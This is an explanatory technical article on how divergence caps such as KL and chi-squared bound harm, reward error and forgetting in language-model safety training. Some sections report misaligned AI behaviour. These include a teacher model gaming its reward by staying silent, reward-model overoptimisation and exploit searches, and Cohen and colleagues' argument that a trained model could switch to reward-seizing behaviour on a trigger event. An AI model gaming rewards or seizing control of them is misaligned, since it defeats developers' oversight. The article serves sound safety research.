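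Suppose a model's harm rate is 0.01 with a guardrail and 0.5 without one, and training lowers the log odds of harm by 2 in both cases. With the guardrail, the harm rate falls to 0.0014 and the minimum KL is 0.006 nats. Without it, the rate falls to 0.12 and the minimum KL is 0.328 nats, 55 times as much. Latif and colleagues point out that training can also move the weights a long way in directions that barely affect guarded responses, with almost no recorded KL.

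The recorded KL was also an average over tokens. It stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but responses averaged roughly 750 to 800 tokens, so the total could have been as high as 1.4 or 1.5 nats per response. That total limits the change in the unsafe rate to about 85 percentage points. Treating 0.0019 as the divergence of a whole response would wrongly lower the limit to 3 points. The 85-point limit applies only to responses with the guardrail, and it is approximate because the software sampled tokens at a reduced temperature, which favours likely tokens, but computed the KL from the unadjusted probabilities.

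## Does staying close to a trusted model keep a model safe?

The inequalities that give the minimum divergence needed to reduce harm also limit how much harm can increase within a given divergence. Suppose developers trust a model P because it almost never causes harm, and they cap the divergence of any modified model Q from P. Harm stays rare only if the cap limits how much more likely a rare response can become. A cap on KL divergence does this poorly because KL divergence measures the increase only by its logarithm.

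### How high can the harm rate rise?

Suppose a trusted model gives a harmful response one time in a million, and another model's divergence from it is capped at 0.1. Among all models with a given harm rate, the two-group reweighting Q\* has the smallest divergence from the trusted model, whether that rate is lower or higher than the trusted model's. So the highest harm rate Q\* can reach within the cap is the highest any model can reach.

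Under a max-divergence cap of 0.1, no response can be more than e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely as it is under the trusted model. If the trusted model's harm rate is one in a million, the new model's harm rate is at most about 1.105 in a million.

The chi-squared divergence of Q\* from P works out to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), so

q ≤ p + √(0.1 · p(1 − p)) = 0.00032

This is about 0.03%, or 317 times the original rate.

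For KL, the condition is kl(q, p) ≤ 0.1. When p is tiny and q is small, kl(q, p) is close to q · (ln(q/p) − 1), which reaches 0.1 at q = 0.0119. The harm rate can therefore rise to about 1.2%, nearly 12,000 times the original.

The table shows the highest possible harm rate under a cap of 0.1 for trusted models of different quality.

| Harm rate of trusted model | Max-divergence | Chi-squared | KL |
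|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.68% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.1 in a trillion | 0.00003% | 0.47% |

If the trusted model's rate of unsafe outputs drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, a millionfold improvement, the chi-squared limit falls by a factor of 1,000 but the KL limit by a factor of only 2.5.

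A cap of 0.1 is stricter under some measures than others, so a fairer comparison sets each cap to allow the same useful change. A KL cap of 0.1, a chi-squared cap of 0.193 and a max-divergence cap of 0.364 each let the probability of a good type of response rise from 50% to 72%. With these caps, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to 1.2% under KL, 0.044% under chi-squared and 1.44 in a million under max-divergence.

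If a trusted model causes harm with probability p, a KL cap of ln(1/p) or more allows a model to cause that harm every time. For one-in-a-million harm, that threshold is 13.8 nats. The 9.14 nats at the end of the BeaverTails curve would be enough to make a model always do something that the base model did once in 9,300 responses. These are worst cases, and a model within the cap may well be harmless, but the cap can't guarantee it.

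### Guarantees from Pinsker's inequality

Safety papers often use Pinsker's inequality, q ≤ p + √(KL/2), instead of the exact formula. For a KL of 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a harm rate of 22%, about 19 times the exact limit. Latif and colleagues' limit on the average harm rate has the Pinsker form.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) gives a looser guarantee for companies that fine-tune a safe model on data uploaded by customers. A guardrail model scores each training response as it unfolds. Where the text looks safe, the model learns to imitate it, and where it looks unsafe, a KL penalty pulls the model back towards the original. The theorem states that

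harm after fine-tuning ≤ original harm + √(2 · KL) + guardrail's miss rate

The KL term is twice what Pinsker's inequality requires, so at 0.1 nats it allows a rise of 45 percentage points even if the guardrail never misses anything. The formula also doesn't need the miss rate, because Pinsker's inequality holds for any two models, however they were trained. A poor guardrail can therefore do damage only by letting the KL grow.

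The experimental results are much better than the theorem guarantees. After fine-tuning on only harmful examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave safe responses to 89.4% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, compared with 90.2% for the original model and 3.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. To guarantee that harm rises by at most one percentage point, the theorem requires a KL below 0.00005 nats. The exact formula allows 0.00055 nats, eleven times as much.

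### Limiting a model's impact on the world

The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes a way to use a powerful model that nobody has shown to be safe. The system mixes that model's next-token probabilities with those of a weaker model known to be harmless. It gives the powerful model as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture's KL divergence from the harmless model within a cap.

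The argument relies on the data-processing inequality. If a model affects the world only through its output, the divergence between its distribution over futures and the trusted model's cannot exceed the divergence between their output distributions. The set B can therefore contain outcomes, such as an AI takeover, instead of responses. This is an advantage over a filter because nobody has to work out which responses would lead to those outcomes.

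A KL cap also suits language better than a limit on the amount of text. In the post's example, a doctor asks which of two drugs to give a patient. The choice takes one bit of information, but the answer may take a dozen tokens. If the harmless model would recommend each drug half the time, always recommending the right one requires a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however long the explanation is.

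The post also suggests dividing the KL budget among many rounds of action, and the square-root limit on reward gains supports this. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats on one response raises its average reward by at most 0.45 standard deviations. Spreading the same 0.1 nats evenly over 1,000 independent responses allows a gain of up to 0.014 standard deviations on each, or 14 in total. The limit on the chance of catastrophe over the whole period stays the same, because it depends on the total KL.

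The post concedes that its bounds on catastrophe are very weak, and that security measures that hold against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one. A commenter objects that even if the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, the KL penalty for making the stabbing certain is only the logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats is enough to raise the chance to 0.47%.

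The commenter would instead restrict the powerful model to the safe model's most likely actions, which together have 98% of its probability. This could work for a choice among a few actions, but not for text. Almost every complete response is very unlikely, so a harmful one may be no rarer than many of the harmless ones that the rule keeps. Applying the rule to each token doesn't help much, because twenty tokens with a probability of 50% each make a response with a probability of about one in a million.

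The post's toy experiment shows that the method can also reduce usefulness. When the harmless model confidently predicted answers unrelated to the task, the method's best reward levelled off well below what the powerful model achieved alone. With an untrained harmless model, which had no strong predictions to overcome, the reward approached the maximum.

### When the trusted model only imitates people

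A cap on divergence from P does little for safety if P only approximates what developers trust. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine the usual case, in which the base model has learned to imitate people.

KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A modified model identical to the imitator has a KL of zero from it, yet KL(modified‖people) is infinite because the modified model sometimes takes an action that people never take.

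Cohen and colleagues then prove that an ideal imitator leaves room for dangerous behaviour. This imitator considers every computer program that could explain the human behaviour it has seen. It halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length, updates the weights on the data and mixes the programs' predictions. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that explains the behaviour so far and add a clause: if a certain unprecedented event occurs, switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
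2. If the clause adds Δ bits, the new program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a share of at least about 2^(−Δ) in its predictions. A model that follows this policy has a KL of at most about Δ · ln 2 from the imitator.

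A clause of 100 bits would need a budget of at most 69 nats, however long the system runs. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so developers could hardly loosen a safe cap as data accumulates.

The theorem matters for safety if near-maximum reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward. It assumes an imitator that no computer can run, but the first half of the argument applies to ordinary models too. If an imitator's prediction of what people would do in a new situation is uncertain, it has to give some probability to actions they would never take, and reward training can make those actions more likely.

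Capping total variation (TV) instead of KL divergence would be even less safe. If people never cause a certain harm and a model imitates them perfectly, any finite KL cap relative to that model keeps the harm rate at zero, while a TV cap of 0.1 allows it to reach 10%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a TV cap, the optimal policy makes only reward-maximising actions more likely.

#### The silent teacher

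Cohen and colleagues tested the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. Training rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The network's design held the teacher to a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

The teacher learned to say nothing because the student then stayed silent too, and each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish the silence, and then needed almost none to continue. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it established the silence only some of the time.

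GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The share of empty responses stayed the same or rose in longer conversations, even though the budget per token was smaller.

The two-outcome formula makes the result less surprising. A budget of 10 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to 76%, and 20 nats can make it certain. The imitation argument adds a reason why the base model gives odd but simple behaviour so much probability to begin with. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly answered a student with silence. The experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple, and silence is not a dangerous behaviour.

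#### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed replacement is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation assigns a 90% probability to the person refusing a request and 10% to answering it, and another assigns 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator refuses with probability 60%, answers with probability 10%, and asks a human for help with probability 30%.

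If the true explanation is in the set, no action has a higher probability under the imitator than under the human. KL(Q‖imitator) is then at least KL(Q‖human), so a cap on the first also caps the second. An action that the human would never take has probability zero under the imitator, so under any finite cap Q must also give it probability zero. The designer can set the plausibility threshold so that the true explanation stays in the set forever with a probability as close to 1 as they choose. Requests for help also become rare over time.

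The guarantee is strong, but nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues say an ensemble of models might approximate one, but they are reluctant to rely on such an approximation where a catastrophe is possible. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit how far a system can surpass it.

### When the reward is wrong

Developers also cap KL to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model's score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL cap can completely fail to limit this damage if X has a heavy tail.

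A reward is called heavy-tailed here if the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−st) with s > 0. If scores under the base model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average score and any positive KL limit, some model reaches the target within the limit. Earlier sections showed that the average of such a reward can grow without limit at a fixed KL. This theorem shows that it can do so even as the KL shrinks to zero.

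The proof raises the chance of a score above t to c/t and leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. The extra c/t of probability moves to scores above t, so the average rises by about c or more. If F(t) is the original chance of a score above t, the KL is at most about

(c/t) · ln(c/(t · F(t)))

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if F(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, the KL is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. The average score still rises by at least about 10 in both cases.

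If the true value V has a light tail and the KL is close to zero, the average of V barely changes, so the score can grow without limit while the responses get no better. The small KL also limits harm. At 0.0003 nats, a harm that had a one-in-a-million probability stays below 0.01%. Despite its name, this result describes a reward model that no longer measures anything useful, not a model that has become dangerous.

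Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for light tails. If the error X and the true value V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This can fail if X and V are not independent. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for a higher score never finds the excellent ones.

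To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. A model that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average score, while moving 13.35 nats from the trusted model. This is strong evidence against exploits of this kind that raise the score much while staying close to the trusted model, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

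Light tails haven't made reward models safe to optimise. Earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls as training pushes the score higher, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent. Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, but it can introduce new errors. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for all losses beyond the cap, however large.

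### The case for chi-squared

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a chi-squared cap does limit the damage from a flawed reward. They require only that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the base model. For any model Q,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · chi-squared)]

where both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under P.

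In the proof, the standardised proxy is r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a noise term with average 0 and standard deviation 1 under P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from P to Q changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The noise term can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) · chi-squared) to the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward. The chi-squared limit on harm follows from the same inequality, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no harm label is √(p(1 − p)).

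With r = 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. A proxy gain below 0.44 does not guarantee any true gain. A developer who knows r can check whether a given model is guaranteed a positive true gain, but Laidlaw and colleagues do not promise that a developer can always find such a model.

The correlation can hold even if the reward model makes large errors on a few rare responses. Suppose it overrates one response in a million by 10 points and is otherwise exact. A KL cap of 0.1 lets that response appear up to 1.2% of the time, which inflates the average score by up to 0.12. A chi-squared cap of 0.1 limits the inflation to 0.003.

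*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows the same difference in the optimal models. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty weight is β, the optimal model under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the trusted model does. Adding a chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to about 1 + R/β. When R/β = 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11, up to constants.

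Their training method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing ln(Q(y)/P(y)) with Q(y)/P(y) + ln(Q(y)/P(y)). They prove that its shortfall from any target model shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of human comparisons and C is 1 plus the target's chi-squared divergence from the base model. DPO's corresponding guarantees depend on the worst-covered model that training could produce, even if the target is close to the base model.

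*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that this dependence on C is unavoidable. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. Any method of choosing responses falls short of the target by at least ¼ · √C · ε in some case. The paper also gives a sampler that matches this limit up to a constant. The sampler accepts each response with a probability that rises linearly with the reward above a threshold, and a fixed chi-squared penalty sets that threshold. In best-of-n, by contrast, the possible loss from reward errors grows with √n. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n became less accurate at large n, while the sampler's accuracy held up.

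The experimental case for replacing KL in chatbots is weaker than the theoretical case. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a small reward model and measured its true reward with a larger one. They also trained a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight, with glucose scores in thousands.

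| Penalty | Chatbot | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |
| Base model, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |

For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs. Either penalty was far better than none. For glucose control, the choice between penalizing actions and penalizing states mattered much more than the choice of divergence. Small changes in each insulin dose barely raise a penalty on actions, but they can add up to dangerous glucose levels, which do raise a penalty on the states the patient reaches. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they would differ for an AI agent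 that acts over many steps.

### The trusted model has to be capable already

A cap on chi-squared divergence limits good behaviour as strictly as bad. Suppose the trusted model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Raising its success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, which is within the range of ordinary training, but a chi-squared divergence of 809. A chi-squared cap strict enough to stop rare harms from becoming common would also prevent this improvement.

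No divergence can avoid this problem, because if a rare skill and a rare harm have the same probability under P, any cap lets them rise to the same level. Caps work best when the trusted model already does useful things often and harmful things almost never. Chi-squared is then a good choice, since a chi-squared cap that lets a common skill rise from 50% to 72% puts a limit on one-in-a-million harm that is 27 times lower than that of a KL cap allowing the same rise. It is a poor choice for teaching a model something it can hardly ever do. Huang, Block and colleagues' guarantee has the same restriction, as the possible shortfall grows with the target's distance from the base model.

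### When the users disagree

A model can also go wrong within a strict KL cap if the training reward misrepresents what people want. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study preference training for users who disagree. They define distortion as the best average utility that any model within the cap could give users, divided by the average utility the trained model gives them. They assume each user prefers one option to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s · difference in utility)), where s measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. They prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s under a KL cap, but grows at most in proportion to s² without one.

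Their example has three possible responses, here with s = 10 and one user in 4,000 in the minority.

| Response | Utility for majority | Utility for minority | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.00025 |
| c | 1 | 0 | almost 1 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons people make involve c. Response a beats c about 0.025% of the time and b beats c about 0.030% of the time, because minority users almost always choose b. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a would win 73% of direct comparisons with b.

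Now suppose the base model gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c. A KL cap of ln 2 is too small to make c common but large enough to move nearly all the probability to either a or b. RLHF moves it to b, which gives users an average utility of 0.00025. Moving it to a would have given them 400 times as much, and even the base model gave them about 200 times as much.

Using a different divergence would not have prevented this. No response became more than about twice as likely, so the max-divergence is only about ln 2 and the chi-squared divergence is about 1. A cap on either divergence stops rare responses from becoming common, but b was already common.

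The example requires comparison data that differ greatly from what the base model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether exponential losses can occur when the two match. They also show that a different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, helps. Instead of using a single reward score, it looks for a model that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other model within the cap. When s is large, its distortion is at most about s/2, or 5 in this example, whatever the base model, comparison data or KL cap. The proof requires only that the models within the cap form a closed convex set, so the guarantee also holds under a chi-squared cap.

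## Does a larger move cost the model more of its abilities?

A minimum divergence is a drawback only if moving the output distribution damages something worth keeping. Developers often fear that it does, and call the ability lost in safety training the "alignment tax". A small enough move provably cannot do much damage, but experiments have so far given mixed results on whether larger moves do.

### What the mathematics guarantees

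The limits on harm rates apply to test scores too. If a test scores each response from 0 to 1, the average score can change by at most the average TV on the test's prompts.

A KL limit gives a similar guarantee. If a model answers 80% of a set of maths questions correctly and KL(Q‖P) averages 0.1 nats on them, the two-outcome formula shows that accuracy stays above about 60%. *TMS* (2026) proves a looser bound, under which the score can change by up to √(2·KL) and accuracy could fall to about 35%.

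*TMS* uses its theorem to explain why KL predicts lost ability, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on the loss and doesn't imply that any loss will happen. For example, if a model used to answer "12" and now answers "The answer is 12", the TV between its old and new output distributions is 1, but its accuracy hasn't changed.

The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which someone measured the divergence. Safety training could move a model 5 nats on harmful requests without changing its answers to maths questions. But training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so training aimed at one kind of prompt can also change the model's answers to others. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when training on a new task makes a model worse at old ones.

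### Does divergence predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model something new. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates answers from another source. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Their RL runs had no KL penalty.

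Forgetting was measured by testing the language model on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of other abilities. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially after training on maths.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor was KL(P‖Q), averaged over prompts from the new task. This is the reverse of the KL that developers normally penalise. Because it uses only new-task prompts, a developer can measure it without listing every old ability. For the same reason, we cannot use the TV guarantee to explain why it predicts forgetting.

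Most of the support comes from a toy problem. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could be perfectly accurate in many ways. The table shows how well each measure predicted forgetting, which is the loss of accuracy on clothing. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

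| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.96 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |

For the language models, the R² for KL(P‖Q) was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a less regular relation. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game called Countdown, then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, including two sets of safety prompts. Their "self-SFT" trains a model on correct answers it wrote before training, while their ordinary SFT uses a larger model's answers. Each cell in the table gives the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points,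 followed by KL(P‖Q).

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

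GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But between the two kinds of SFT, the version that moved further forgot less in four rows out of six. Across all the results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Pooling the tasks may hide a stronger relationship within each task, because KL values are far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks. Chen, Razin and colleagues also estimated each KL from only 100 examples.

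Other comparisons are just as mixed. *GFT* (2026), which uses KL as a stand-in for forgetting, found that SFT moved further than GRPO and lost more on general reasoning tests. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation after training on one dataset and often a negative one after training on another, but each correlation rested on only six models. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), old skills declined as KL rose under a training method that made random changes to the weights, but were unrelated to KL under GRPO. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty that kept the models from drifting steadily away, and a relation is hard to detect when KL barely varies.

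### From correlation to cause

Divergence and forgetting could be correlated because a third factor, such as a high learning rate, increases both. Experiments that deliberately change the divergence are better evidence that it causes forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment on the digit problem. Suppose the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 for some even digit, and shares the remaining 0.20 among the odd labels. Training it to answer "0" for every even digit makes it perfectly accurate and moves it ln(1/0.16) = 1.83 nats. Removing the odd labels and scaling up the even ones proportionally is just as accurate but moves it only 0.22 nats. This second target is the safe-conditioned distribution, with wrong answers in place of harmful ones. The network forgot less when trained by SFT on labels drawn from this closest target than when trained by RL.

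The training method and final accuracy stayed the same in this experiment, so the choice of target must have caused the difference. But this doesn't show that output divergence itself does the damage. Labels close to the network's existing answers also require smaller changes inside the network, and that may be why it keeps its old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain the mechanism.

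*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a KL penalty during SFT on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A penalty weight of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but slowed learning of the new task somewhat. A weight of 0.001 still reduced forgetting substantially, and the models learned the new task slightly better than with no penalty.

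Conversely, Chen, Razin and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO. The gains and losses barely changed, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The two results are compatible if RL keeps the model close to its starting point even without the penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute that closeness to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the current model. They found that RL stayed close and forgot little even when it learned only from correct answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues also credit on-policy data, but for RL's resistance to forgetting, not for its closeness to the starting model. In their tests, SFT forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

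Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, RL with a yes-or-no reward converges to the closest model that always earns the reward. In that setting, training leads to the closest harmless model even without a KL penalty. The proof allows for errors in each round of training if their total is finite, but it assumes a family of models with a convenient geometry, which neural networks generally lack.

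### Varying the KL penalty in safety training

Few of these experiments were about making models safer. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. The researchers noticed that safety-trained models are more certain of each next token when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. Their method, SIRL, therefore rewards a model for confident responses and needs no labels for what is safe. They repeated the training with different KL penalty weights β and measured the share of attacks that the model resisted, averaged over 20 attack methods.

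The last column of the table gives the minimum average KL on the attack prompts, calculated from the two-outcome formula with an assumed starting defence rate of 84.3%. That is the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose main result matches the one here at β = 0.001.

| β | Attacks resisted | Minimum average KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.155 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.135 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 0.113 |
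| 0.01 | 93.6% | 0.041 |

The weakest penalty produced the safest model but lowered its scores by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 3.7 points on the HumanEval programming test. At β = 0.005, the model resisted nearly as many attacks and had the best general scores of the sweep, with 71.6 on BBH and 61.3 on HumanEval. Llama scored 70.9 and 59.1 before training.

Resisting 99.7% of attacks instead of 98.3% requires only about 0.04 nats more divergence on the attack prompts and none on reasoning or programming questions. The lost points therefore came from movement the safety gain did not require. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to refusal patterns. They did not report how far each model moved, so the sweep links ability to the penalty weight and only indirectly to divergence.

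Their comparison of training methods shows even more clearly that a larger safety gain need not come with more damage. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT raised the defence rate from 82.8% to 86.6%, which requires moving the output distribution by an average of at least 0.005 nats, and cut the model's score on a maths test from 77.6 to 31.8. SIRL raised the defence rate to 99.9%, which requires at least 0.18 nats, and the maths score rose to 78.6.

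### Safety that survives later training

Fine-tuning a safe model on another task, such as maths, can make it less safe. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which several models were given safety training and then fine-tuned on school maths problems under many settings. Both safety and helpfulness fell as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions. Helpfulness nearly collapsed at a distance of around 0.3 nats per token, or 60 nats over a 200-token response. Larger models lost less at the same distance.

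Their method, FRPO, prepares a model for this during safety training. Instead of the average reward, it maximises the lowest average reward that any model within a given KL budget of the trained one could have. The worst such model is an exponential tilt towards low rewards, so the reward part of the objective becomes

−λ · ln(average of exp(−r(y)/λ))

where a smaller λ corresponds to a larger budget. Suppose one model earns a reward of 0.9 every time, while another earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both average 0.9, but with λ = 0.2 this objective gives the first 0.90 and the second only 0.45. Later training could easily make the second model's occasional failures common.

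How much a model forgets depends on its starting point as well as on how far fine-tuning moves it. After the early stage of fine-tuning, models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety reward than GRPO models at the same KL. In another comparison, a GRPO model and an FRPO model both scored 73.0% on a maths test before fine-tuning on code. Afterwards the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the FRPO model 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost identical.

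Sabbaghi and colleagues also varied the KL penalty during safety training itself. Up to a point, letting the model move further in this first stage left it safer after the later fine-tuning. A tight limit on movement leaves little room to find a model that is consistently safe, so moving further can protect an ability, in this case safe behavior. The comparison covered only settings where the model stayed helpful and its output stayed varied, so it doesn't show that unlimited movement would be harmless.

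### A geometric theory of the alignment tax

If some large moves do no damage and some small ones do, the direction of the move may matter more than its size. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) builds a theory on this idea. It treats the numbers in one layer of the network as a point in d-dimensional space, and assumes that safety and each ability have their own directions. Training shifts the point by δ, whose length can be at most B. The safety gain ΔS is the part of δ along the safety direction, and the change in an ability ΔC is the part along that ability's direction.

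If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain for a given change in ability is

ΔS = ΔC · cos α + sin α · √(B² − ΔC²)

This follows from splitting the shift into a part of length ΔC along the ability direction and a part of length at most √(B² − ΔC²) at right angles to it. The safety direction has components cos α along the first and sin α along the second. The table shows some cases with B = 1, where the largest possible safety gain is 1 at every angle.

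| Angle α | Largest safety gain with ability unchanged | Ability change at a safety gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +1.00 |
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 180° | 0 | −1.00 |

At 120°, safety and ability conflict, but a developer can still get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing any ability. A larger budget B allows more safety at every level of ability, so in this theory a larger move does not by itself reduce ability.

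The formula implies that safety and ability rise together at an angle of 0° and conflict at 180°, but Young describes 0° as the hardest case, in which any safety gain reduces ability. Young's "tax rate" has the same problem. For a single ability it is cos²α, and squaring removes the sign, so the rate is identical for an ability that safety training would improve and one it would damage. Predicting a loss also requires knowing whether the angle is above 90°.

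The budget B limits movement inside the network, while the bounds on harm limit movement in its outputs. Young connects them with the approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the internal shift and the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to a shift in each direction. Young then assumes the output is equally sensitive in all directions. In a real network, a short shift in one direction might change the output far more than a long shift in another. The approximation also holds only for small changes, whereas removing near-certain harm requires a KL divergence of several nats.

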